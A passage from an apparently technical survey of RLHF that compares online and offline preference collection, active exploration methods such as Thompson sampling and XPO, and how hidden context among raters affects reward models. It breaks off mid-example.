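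In an early test on simulated robot movements and Atari games, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compared preference labels collected throughout training with labels collected only at the beginning. With labels only from the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same volley going endlessly. A program generated the labels from the real reward, 5,500 for each Atari game, so human error cannot explain the failure.

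The researchers also collected labels unevenly in the normal procedure, starting quickly and halving the rate each time the number of training steps doubled. This gave the policy a usable reward model early and left some labels for behaviour that appeared later.

Bai and colleagues tested Anthropic's weekly rounds of feedback on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to those trained on the initial data. Because the updated models had also learned from more comparisons, the researchers then trained two policies for helpfulness with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One used only comparisons of responses from the initial models. The other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the initial models, models that wrote several responses and kept the one a reward model scored highest, and the weekly updated models.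 Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three sources.

More data therefore cannot explain the whole gain. However, the mixture also contained better and more varied responses than the initial data, including some from policies trained on earlier feedback. The experiment does not show how much each difference contributed.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the closest recent test of collecting new labels in every round. In each of its four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters and compared responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 or 160 million. In the first round, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores for the policy collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its initial version passed about 200, a very large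 drift. By the fourth round, the scores no longer collapsed at that distance for policies that restarted from the initial weights.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first. A variant that used only the newest labels in each round kept the amount of data constant, and it still did much better in the fourth round than in the first. As in the experiment by Bai and colleagues, it mattered which responses the raters had seen as well as how many.

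Wolf and colleagues also tracked the reward model's errors within rounds. In every round, the reward model's scores moved closer to the judge's as the policy approached the kind of responses in the reward model's training data, then diverged again as the policy moved further away. Later reward models were more robust. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design.

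Policies that continued from the previous round's weights also did not recover from severe over-optimisation, and their average score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero. Restarting from the initial policy, as in periodic RLHF, was safer but lost any gains from earlier optimisation. Both the policy and the reward models were very small by current standards, and the judge's preferences never changed, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well repeated rounds would track the preferences of real people who change their minds.

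### The effect of on-policy sampling alone

Much of the evidence for online training involves no new human labels. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write in *RLHF Workflow* that online iterative RLHF is widely reported to beat offline training by a large margin, but their own recipe replaces human raters with a preference model built from public datasets. Comparisons without new human labels mainly measure the benefit of sampling from the current policy.

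Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied that benefit in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of raters to relabel four public datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online method used the same labels to train a preference model of the same size as the policy, then used that model to judge new pairs of responses from the current policy. Both methods minimised the same loss.

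Both policies improved at first and then got worse as they moved away from the initial policy. The online policy usually did better at the same KL divergence, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though many settings were tried for the offline method and only one for the online method. Both started from the same labels, so new information about raters cannot explain the difference.

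Online training may gain from wider coverage, since the policy trains on many more responses, but Tang and colleagues found that timing also mattered. They saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline policy on them in random order. In the original order, the offline run would have repeated the online one exactly. In random order, it did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chat data, where it came close to the online result. Slight shuffling did no harm. With this loss, then, the data had to include the right responses and present them at roughly the stage when the policy was writing similar ones.

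Training the offline policy on better responses didn't help much either. The researchers built a dataset in which both responses to each prompt came from the fully trained online policy. The offline policy trained on this dataset improved only slightly on its starting point and still performed far worse than the online policy.

They also checked whether online training does better because its judge is more accurate. Preference models did predict the labels better than policies used as judges, which fits the suggestion by Swamy and colleagues that judging responses is easier than producing them. But the offline policies that predicted the labels better did not produce better responses. Offline training often improved a policy's predictions by making both responses in a pair less likely, with a larger drop for the losing one, and this does not directly train the policy to produce good responses.

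Two other changes reduced online training's advantage without removing it. With a simpler loss that only imitates the winning response, the advantage remained on most of the datasets. It shrank slowly as policies grew, up to 11 billion parameters.

Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone cannot account for the gap, but their results make this less certain for other losses and larger models. With the simpler loss, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, the shuffled data also came closer to the online result on two of the three tasks. In the fixed datasets that worked best, at least one response in each pair came from the initial policy, which suggests that offline training needs data close to where the policy starts. The theory of coverage doesn't account for this need, because it assumes that a learner can make full use of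 any comparison in its data, in whatever order.

### Whether occasional updates or fixed data are enough

Recent work suggests that sampling need not be fully online. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often they refreshed the copy of the model that writes responses. They never refreshed it in the offline version, and refreshed it after every weight update in the online version. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests, and scores on two tests of general instruction following with GPT-4o as the judge.

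| Version | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

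In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after each one. The results for instruction following are slightly less clear. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o scored the version refreshed every 10 updates well below the online one, but an older GPT-4 judge gave them nearly equal scores of 59.4 and 60.1. Offline DPO was clearly worse on all four tests.

This does not show that long rounds are enough. In the instruction-following experiment, one pass through the 1,000 training prompts took 32 updates, so ten updates covered about 300 prompts, while rounds with human raters often contain tens of thousands of comparisons. When Lanchantin and colleagues waited 100 updates, training became unstable, though other settings might have prevented that. If the result carries over to human feedback, raters could label a few hundred pairs at a time, and training would not have to pause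 for labels after every update.

The rewards in these experiments came from an automatic answer checker for mathematics and a fixed reward model for instruction following. So the table, like the study by Tang and colleagues, measures the benefit of fresh samples, not fresh judgements. The fixed reward model also had drawbacks. It gave higher scores to long answers, and the policy's responses grew longer. Online training on instruction following alone lowered the policy's score on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0.

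Most of these comparisons use DPO or a close relative, and a better offline method might recover part of what on-policy sampling now provides. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online learning often gives better results but argues that offline learning still deserves study, especially with methods that go beyond DPO. Some evidence suggests that DPO itself is partly responsible for the weaker offline results. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites a finding that the reward implied by a DPO policy can be up to 7% less accurate than a separate reward model on unfamiliar data.

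Choosing the data carefully could recover more. *OffSeeker* (2026) proposes offline DPO for agents that research a question over many steps, because online reinforcement learning is expensive for such tasks. The initial model makes several attempts at each task, and a language model scores them. The two best and two worst attempts form four pairs, for about 21,000 pairs in total. All the attempts come from the model to be trained, so the data are close to its starting point, which should help, judging by Tang and colleagues' results. Tang and colleagues also cite work in which online training had no clear advantage when the offline data already contained the responses that the reward model scored highest.

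Sampling only from the current policy may not be ideal either. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes methods that learn faster by mixing the policy's responses with others drawn uniformly. This makes sense because a policy will hardly ever produce the one-in-a-million response without added exploration.

A fixed dataset can therefore be enough for one improvement if it comes from the initial policy and already contains good responses. Preparing for several improvements in a row is harder, because the responses that need comparing in the third depend on how the first two changed the policy. Tang and colleagues note that an offline algorithm whose dataset is repeatedly updated is in effect an online one. The practical dispute is then mostly about how often to collect new data. The evidence favours short rounds over a single collection, but not necessarily over slightly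 longer rounds. Asghari and colleagues also found shorter rounds better.

### What the rounds correct

Further rounds of feedback improve the estimate of what raters prefer across many prompts and keep it accurate as new versions of the model write new kinds of responses. They provide no information about which of the raters a particular user resembles.

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a brief answer to some question and 40% prefer a detailed one. As labels accumulate, the difference between the two answers' Bradley–Terry scores approaches $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If the reference policy produces both kinds equally often and $\beta=0.1$, training raises the share of brief answers to 98%, so four users in ten almost always get the kind they like less. Collecting another 25,000 comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

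The delay also remains. In the project by Bai and colleagues, a crowdworker chose between two replies at each step of a conversation. The choice could influence the rest of that conversation, but the model's weights didn't change until the next weekly update. The gains from further rounds are therefore evidence of property 1 between episodes, not within them.

The 2017 experiments came closer to assistance, because the same person could set a goal and judge the system's progress towards it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* describes its set-up as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person can only state preferences. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The robot learned what they wanted over many practice attempts, but within each attempt it acted as if its current estimate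 of the reward were correct.

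## Choosing comparisons for what they teach

In most RLHF systems, raters compare randomly sampled responses, whether or not the comparison is likely to reveal anything new. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. In active exploration, an algorithm uses what it has learned so far to select the responses for comparison. Active exploration is the technique in iterated preference learning that comes closest to property 3, which is seeking information for its value to the task.

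### What passive sampling misses

In the earlier example, missing a good response with a probability of one in a million barely lowered the training objective because $\beta$ was 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, a lead of 2 points multiplies the response's weight by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the best policy gives it 99.8% of the time, but passive sampling is still no more likely to find it.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can make online DPO fail even with only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy that gives the better response so rarely that online DPO may stay well short of the best policy for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ comparisons. That is about 260 for $\beta=0.02$ and about 134,000 for $\beta=0.01$. The same argument applies to offline and iterative DPO.

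This is a worst case, in which comparisons involving one response give no information about another. A real language model generalises between similar responses and may gradually reach the rare one.

### Optimism

An optimistic learner assumes that untested responses are as good as its data allow. It finds a good response if the assumption is right, and if not, raters reject the response and the learner corrects its estimate.

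*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) gives the general form of several such methods. Ordinary RLHF picks the reward function that fits the comparisons best. An optimistic version picks

$$r_{t+1}=\arg\max_{r}\big\{-\mathcal{L}(r;\mathcal{D}_t)+\alpha\,J(r)\big\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on the comparisons so far, $J(r)$ is the highest value of the training objective that any policy could reach if $r$ were true, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. Where many comparisons fix a score, raising it would spoil the fit. The inflation therefore goes mainly to uncertain scores, and the policy tries the responses that have them.

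Searching over reward functions in this way is usually far too expensive. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, achieves something similar by adding one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}}(\pi)=\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w-h_l)\big).$$

The second sum is the DPO loss. In each comparison, one response comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference policy. The added term lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses, leaving more for other responses.

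Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives A and B about half the time each and C only 0.1% of the time. Raters have found A and B equally good, and nobody has compared C with anything. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so it is the same whether the policy gives C 0.1% of the time or 50%. If every reference response drawn so far was A or B, the term XPO adds to the loss is lower when the policy gives C more often. XPO therefore moves probability to C, which then appears in the next comparisons, and the raters' judgments determine whether the policy keeps giving it.

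The link to optimism comes from the equation behind DPO, which one can rearrange as

$$\beta\log Z(x)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The left-hand side is the value that the best policy can reach on prompt $x$. If the data fix the score of an ordinary response, lowering that response's probability means assuming that this value is higher, and so that a better response exists.

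Xie and colleagues prove that XPO's shortfall shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ even if the reference policy has poor coverage. The guarantee requires only that some distribution of responses would cover all the policies under consideration reasonably well. It also contains a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of possible rewards, which is about 22,000 for a range of 5 points. The factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters almost always choose a response that is far better, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is. As its title indicates, *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling* aims to remove this dependence.

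The practical evidence for XPO is weaker than the theory. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, using a preference model instead of raters. XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for iterative DPO without the added term. But they warn that changing the random seed can move such scores by 3 or 4 points, which is more than either gain.

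*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) also raises a theoretical doubt by proving that the usual way of adding an exploration bonus can fail to produce optimism when training includes a KL penalty. One possible reason is in the formula for $J$. With a KL penalty, a small increase in a response's score raises $J(r)$ by that increase times the response's probability under the best policy for $r$. So the bonus gives a stronger incentive to inflate the scores of responses that this policy already favours than the scores of responses it rarely gives.

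Optimism is the reverse of the caution that offline learning needs. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both from one formula. If the belief about a response's reward follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the effective reward is

$$\tilde r=\mu\pm\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

with a plus for optimism and a minus for caution. Take $\beta=0.5$, one response with $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.2$, and another with $\mu=0.8$ and $\sigma=0.6$. An optimist scores them 1.04 and 1.16 and tries the uncertain one. A cautious learner scores them 0.96 and 0.44 and avoids it. A developer can reasonably do both, exploring optimistically while raters are judging the responses and releasing a policy trained cautiously.

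### Sampling from a belief

The formula needs a value for $\sigma$, but an ordinary reward model outputs only a single score, whether thousands of comparisons support it or none do. The common remedy is an ensemble, a set of reward models that start from different random weights and learn from the same comparisons. To save computation, they usually share most of one language model and differ only in a small final network called a head. The heads' scores differ more where data are scarce, so the ensemble serves as a rough belief about what raters prefer.

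Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling after a 1933 paper, uses this belief to choose responses. It picks one head at random and selects the response that head scores highest. If seven of ten heads rank response A first and three rank response B first, the algorithm tries B 30% of the time. As comparisons accumulate, the heads converge and the algorithm stops trying the worse response. Double Thompson sampling forms a pair by repeating the draw until it produces a different response.

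Dwaracherla and colleagues compared double Thompson sampling with passive exploration and with infomax, which selects the pair whose predicted winner is most uncertain across the ensemble's ten heads. Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the raters. The language model stayed fixed, and the finished system returned whichever of 100 candidates its learned reward model scored highest. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000.

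Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers suggest that Infomax uses comparisons on any response with an uncertain score, including those that earlier feedback has shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling compares only responses that at least one head ranks first.

They also followed a single prompt for which the simulator preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time. A method with a single reward estimate and no measure of uncertainty ended up favouring the wrong response. Double Thompson sampling also favoured the wrong response at times, but its uncertainty range always included the right answer, and it eventually came to favour the right response.

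The best rule also depends on who sees the responses. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between learning from live users and learning from paid annotators. When a chatbot asks a user to choose between two replies, both should be good because the user came for help, so the algorithm for users is double Thompson sampling, which selects both replies by Thompson sampling. An annotator loses nothing by reading a bad reply, so the algorithm for annotators selects only the first response this way. The second is the response for which the heads' predictions of the annotator's choice vary most.

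Unlike Dwaracherla and colleagues, they also trained the policy. They used randomly chosen heads to label some of its training pairs, so that the policy kept proposing responses that at least some heads scored highly. In summarisation experiments with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model in place of annotators, the method needed between a fifth and a half as many comparisons as passive online DPO to reach the same performance. XPO gave a small final gain over passive sampling with the smallest model but fell short with larger ones.

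Liu and colleagues then tested the two rules against one that selects pairs by uncertainty alone. The table ranks the three rules by the quality of the responses shown during learning and by how quickly the resulting policy improved.

| Rule | Responses shown during learning | Improvement of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling (for live users) | Best | Slowest |
| Thompson sampling plus uncertainty (for annotators) | Between the others | Fastest |
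| Uncertainty alone | Worst | Between the others |

Choosing comparisons only for information gave the worst service to the people comparing the responses. The policy also learned more slowly than when comparisons were chosen for both information and reward.

### Selecting the most uncertain pair

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari et al., 2026), whose offline, periodic and online versions of RLHF appear above, reports the largest gain from active exploration. Its fourth version, information-directed exploration, adds an ensemble of 100 reward heads to online RLHF and uses the ensemble to select pairs. The policy is again the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The algorithm processes each batch of 64 prompts in five steps.

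1. The policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt. It draws every token from the five most likely ones, which keeps the responses varied.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of responses, every head $k$ predicts the probability $p_k$ that a rater would choose one over the other.
3. The algorithm sends the labeller the pair for which $p_k$ varies most across the 100 heads.
4. The 64 choices update the main reward model and then, separately, each of the heads.
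5. The policy trains on the main model's estimates, with the small positive nudge that keeps online training from collapsing.

Each head adds the outputs of two small networks to the main model's score. One network learns from the comparisons, while the other stays fixed at its random initial weights, so the heads still differ where there are no data to make them agree. These networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

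Variance across heads distinguishes two reasons why a model can't predict a choice. If all 100 heads put the probability at 0.5, the raters are evenly split. The variance is zero, and the model would learn nothing from another label. If half the heads put it at 0.1 and half at 0.9, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.16, and one label would favour one half of the ensemble over the other.

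One prompt asked for the sentiment of a remark that about a fifth of people's water intake comes from food. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", so the labeller's choice showed which sentiment they thought the remark expressed.

### The measured gain and the projected one

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this algorithm matched the performance of offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The researchers measured performance as the average probability, over 1,000 held-out prompts, that the labeller would prefer the trained policy's response to the initial model's.

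The tenfold gain is that of the complete algorithm over offline RLHF, so it includes the effects of continual updates and the nudge as well as selection. Asghari and colleagues report large contributions from both online learning and exploration.

The simulated feedback also limits the result. As in the other three versions, the same reward model supplied every label and judged the finished policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit one of the reward model's errors would have scored well on the test too.

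The paper's more striking figure, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

to the results of each method, where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. They then extended both curves and found that offline RLHF would need a billion labels to match what their algorithm would achieve with a million. For offline RLHF, this goes 5,000 times beyond the 200,000 comparisons in the experiment.

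Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. If the gain is exactly tenfold at 20,000 comparisons and 1,000-fold at a million, the exponent $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 2, the gain at a million comparisons would be 500-fold. The curve also assumes that the win rate keeps approaching 100% as labels accumulate, but the performance of every method that Dwaracherla and colleagues tested appeared to level off, which they attribute to the limited size of their reward models.

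### When random pairs do as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reach a much less favourable conclusion about active selection. They compared active preference learning (APL) with choosing pairs at random in online DPO, using four models of up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following tasks. APL first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable. Among these, it picks the pairs with the largest difference in the reward that the DPO policy implies.

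APL did not consistently improve win rate with judges ranging from a small reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5. It also made each cycle of selecting, labelling and updating take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that pretraining already gives models most of what they need, and that the models' responses vary enough for random pairs to supply the rest.

APL did help in one case where training was unstable. When the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points with one reward model as the judge and 12 with another. With APL, accuracy hardly changed. The effect was much smaller with the Llama model and the smaller Qwen model.

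This result is compatible with that of Asghari and colleagues, because APL's rule for choosing pairs is nearly the opposite of theirs. A difference of 3 points in implied reward means the policy already predicts the rater's choice with 95% confidence. A label on such a pair usually confirms the prediction, but when it doesn't, it corrects a large error. APL also has no ensemble, so it cannot distinguish a well-supported prediction from a guess. Liu and colleagues earlier found that APL's advantage over passive sampling disappeared as models grew, while their own ensemble method kept its advantage.

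The algorithm therefore depends heavily on a good uncertainty estimate. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the variance estimate from an ensemble of five heads has a typical error of 71%. By the same formula, the error with 100 heads is 14%. But adding heads does not remove mistakes that they all share. If every head overrates confident-sounding answers, their predictions agree and the variance is low, so the algorithm is unlikely to select those answers for a rater to check.

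### Information gain against value of information

All of these rules look for informative comparisons, but property 3 asks for information in proportion to its worth. Let $o$ be the answer to a question and $a$ the action that follows. The information gain is

$$H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_o\big[H(\theta\mid o)\big],$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The value of information is

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a\mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta)\mid o]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta)].$$

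Only the second formula contains the reward $R$.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a folder of reports and write a summary. The assistant assigns equal probability to her wanting British or American spelling, and 90% probability to being allowed to delete old drafts. The loss from a wrong guess is 0.02 for the spelling and 5 for the drafts, whichever way the guess is wrong.

| Question | Belief | Information gain | Expected loss from guessing | Value of asking |
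|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which spelling? | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.5 × 0.02 | 0.01 |
| May the drafts go? | 90/10 | 0.47 bits | 0.1 × 5 | 0.5 |

An assistant that maximised information gain would ask about the spelling, while one that maximised the value of information would ask about the drafts, since that answer is worth 50 times as much. If each question also took up user time and patience worth 0.05, the second assistant would not ask about the spelling. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm never skips a question in this way, because it requests one comparison for every prompt.

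Their rule takes some account of the stakes, because raters' choices are less reliable than answers to direct questions. If raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and scores measure the stakes, someone who prefers British spelling by 0.02 picks it only 50.5% of the time, so comparing spellings would reveal almost nothing. Someone who prefers an option by 5 picks it 99.3% of the time. The heads' predictions would therefore vary far more for the pair that differs over the drafts, and the algorithm would select that pair.

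But fitted scores measure how consistently raters choose, which can differ greatly from how much the choice matters. If nine in ten raters pick the familiar spelling, it leads by 2.2 points. If raters miss a destructive action so often that the safe response wins only 60% of comparisons, the safe response leads by 0.4. Large stakes also become indistinguishable, because leads of 5 and 10 points both produce near-certain choices.

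More generally, on-policy candidates already keep the queries fairly relevant. The algorithm can compare only responses that the current policy gives to prompts like those of real users, so it won't use labels on far-fetched questions such as where someone would hide from aliens. As the policy improves, poor responses drop out of the candidates and no longer use up labels. This may explain why selecting pairs by variance alone worked well for Asghari and colleagues, although the similar infomax rule had fallen behind in the earlier study, where the candidates came from a fixed language model. The two studies also differ in scale and algorithm, and Asghari and colleagues did not test double Thompson sampling, so a rule that takes reward into account might still do better.

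On-policy sampling makes comparisons only partly relevant to what the policy does. It limits which pairs the algorithm can choose from, but selection by variance ignores how much the answer to a comparison would improve the policy's behavior. Thompson sampling goes further by concentrating on responses that might be best, though it doesn't calculate the value of an answer either.

### Whose question it is

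Even a rule that calculated this value would calculate it for the developer, whose labels affect many later conversations. If the choice of spelling arises 100 times as often as the question of deleting drafts, settling it is worth $100\times0.01=1$ in total, compared with 0.5 for the drafts. The developer should then ask raters about spelling first, but the assistant in the example should still ask its user about the drafts.

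In these experiments, a simulated rater answers the queries during training. When a chatbot asks a live user to compare two replies, the rater is also the person it is helping, but the algorithm of Liu and colleagues uses her choice to train the policy for later prompts. None of these methods teaches the policy to ask the user a clarifying question so that it can use the answer to decide what to do next. In a conversation of several turns, a response can be useful for what it leads to, but Dwaracherla and colleagues leave such conversations to future research.

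Better-chosen comparisons do not help users in the minority, as with the brief and detailed answers earlier. If the 90% in the example is the share of users who allow the deletion, an assistant that acts on it deletes the drafts of the one user in ten who wanted to keep them.

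## Uncertainty about the user within one conversation

An assistant with property 2 would remain unsure whether its user is that one in ten, and this doubt would affect what it did before deleting anything. Laidlaw and colleagues list this explicit uncertainty as one advantage of assistance games over RLHF. The argument that further rounds of feedback do not close this gap has three premises.

The reward model combines many people's choices into one score and has no input that identifies the user. A new round of preference collection only adds more choices to the same data.

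Training then treats that score as correct. Even Asghari and colleagues' algorithm uses its ensemble only to choose comparisons and trains the policy on a single estimate. The ensemble's spread also shrinks as labels accumulate, but a 60–40 split among users does not.

Finally, the weights stay fixed during an episode, so nothing a user reveals in one message changes the network that processes the next.

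None of these premises depends on the number of rounds. Fixed weights rule out less than they seem to. But pooled comparisons and a single score cause problems even in a small example.

### A brief answer, a detailed answer or a question

Suppose again that 60% of users want a brief answer and 40% want a detailed one. A user gets a value of 1 from the kind she wants and 0 from the other. The assistant can also ask her which kind she wants and then provide it, but answering the question takes time and patience, which reduces the value to her by 0.1.

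Giving every user a brief answer yields an average reward of 0.6, and giving every user a detailed one yields 0.4. Asking first yields 0.9, after a penalty of 0.1 for the question. The user's reply has a value of information of 0.4, four times the penalty, so an assistant that maximised expected reward would ask.

Now suppose raters with the same mix of wishes compare whole conversations, including the answer that follows the question, and each picks the conversation worth more to her. The 60% who want brevity choose the immediate brief answer, which gives them 1 instead of 0.9. The other 40% choose the question, which gives them 0.9 instead of 0, so asking loses 60 to 40. The majority gains 0.1 from its choice and the minority would gain 0.9 from the alternative, but a comparison doesn't record the size of these gains.

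The result changes if raters choose with the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model. A rater who wants brevity is then almost indifferent, and picks the question with probability $\sigma(0.9-1)\approx0.475$. One who wants detail picks it with probability $\sigma(0.9-0)\approx0.711$. Overall, asking wins

$$0.6\times0.475+0.4\times0.711\approx0.57$$

of the comparisons. The randomness helps because people make more "mistakes" when little is at stake, so the frequency of their choices carries some information about how much they care. Much more consistent raters would remove that information. If every reward counted more than about 16 times as much in their choices, asking would lose again.

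How much of the conversation raters see also matters. If they judge only the next message, the question has an immediate value of –0.1, because it carries a 0.1 penalty and provides no answer yet.

| What raters compare | How they choose | Share preferring the question to the brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations | Strict preference | 40% |
| Whole conversations | Bradley–Terry | 57% |
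| Next message only | Strict preference | 0% |
| Next message only | Bradley–Terry | 34% |

Further rounds would make the estimate of each percentage more precise but would not change the percentage itself. If the reference policy asks as often as it answers briefly, has no other options, and $\beta=0.1$, a 57% preference for asking produces a policy that asks 94% of the time, while a 40% preference produces one that asks 2% of the time. With the 40% preference, later rounds would also contain few questions for raters to judge.

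A developer could change the outcome by changing the rating task. If raters did not know which kind of answer the user wanted, and considered everyone who might have sent the prompt, they would compare 0.9 with 0.6 and always choose the question. Numerical ratings of whole conversations would also favour asking, if raters used the same scale.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity, her mood or the instructions she was following. Here it is the kind of answer she wants. If $u(a,z)$ is the value of response $a$ to a rater with hidden context $z$, the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$ is

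$$p(a,b)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[O(a,b,z)\big],$$

where $O$ is 1 if $u(a,z)$ is larger than $u(b,z)$, 0 if it is smaller and one half if they are equal. This is the strict-preference rule from the example. The sizes of the utilities disappear once $O$ has compared them.

They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons of this kind ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that averages the share of comparisons a response wins against each alternative. In the example, the brief answer wins 60% against either rival, the question wins 40% against the brief answer and 60% against the detailed one, and the detailed answer wins 40% against either. The averages are 60%, 50% and 40%, so the reward model ranks the brief answer first even though asking the question has the highest expected reward.

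The theorem assumes that raters see every pair equally often, whereas on-policy rounds concentrate on the responses the current policy gives. Sampling on-policy would not help here. Raters prefer the brief answer to each alternative by the same margin, so it has the highest fitted score whichever pairs are most common.

A better learning algorithm would not help either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by expected utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. In the example, suppose that asking reduced utility by 0.9 instead of 0.1, and so was worth only 0.1 to everyone. Users who want brevity would still rank the brief answer first, the question second and the detailed answer last, and users who want detail would still have the reverse order. Every comparison would therefore have the same result as before, but the best policy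 would now be to answer briefly without asking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own example has higher stakes. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but students who can't afford college without the grant lose a great deal. Giving more weight to strong preferences would correct this, though they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

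Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ and sets the chance that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ at

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike the spread of an ensemble, this spread does not vanish with unlimited data, because it represents disagreement between raters or between the standards they apply.

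The researchers tested the method on public comparisons from Anthropic, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model's inputs did not include which criterion each rater had used. The responses accounted for 53% of the variation in estimated scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. The lower figure for the combined data showed that the inputs were missing relevant information.

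A developer can use the spread to make a system more cautious. A second version of the method predicts the probability of each of several score levels, and the researchers ranked responses by the 1% quantile of this distribution, a score near its low end. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model ranked the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the cautious model. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

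In the brief-or-detailed example, the same caution could favour asking, because either immediate answer is worthless to some users, while asking has some value for all of them. But this is still true when asking reduces the reward by 0.9, so a cautious system would ask then too, and get a reward of 0.1 instead of 0.6.

A distribution over raters is a reasonable starting belief about a new user. To have property 2, the assistant must also update that belief as the user writes, so that it can treat her differently from the next user.

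### Updating a belief with fixed weights

The conversation so far is part of a language model's input, so its estimate of what a user wants can change even though its weights do not. Suppose that 40% of the users who want a brief answer begin with "quick question", and only 5% of those who want a detailed one do. After reading those words, the probability that the user wants brevity is

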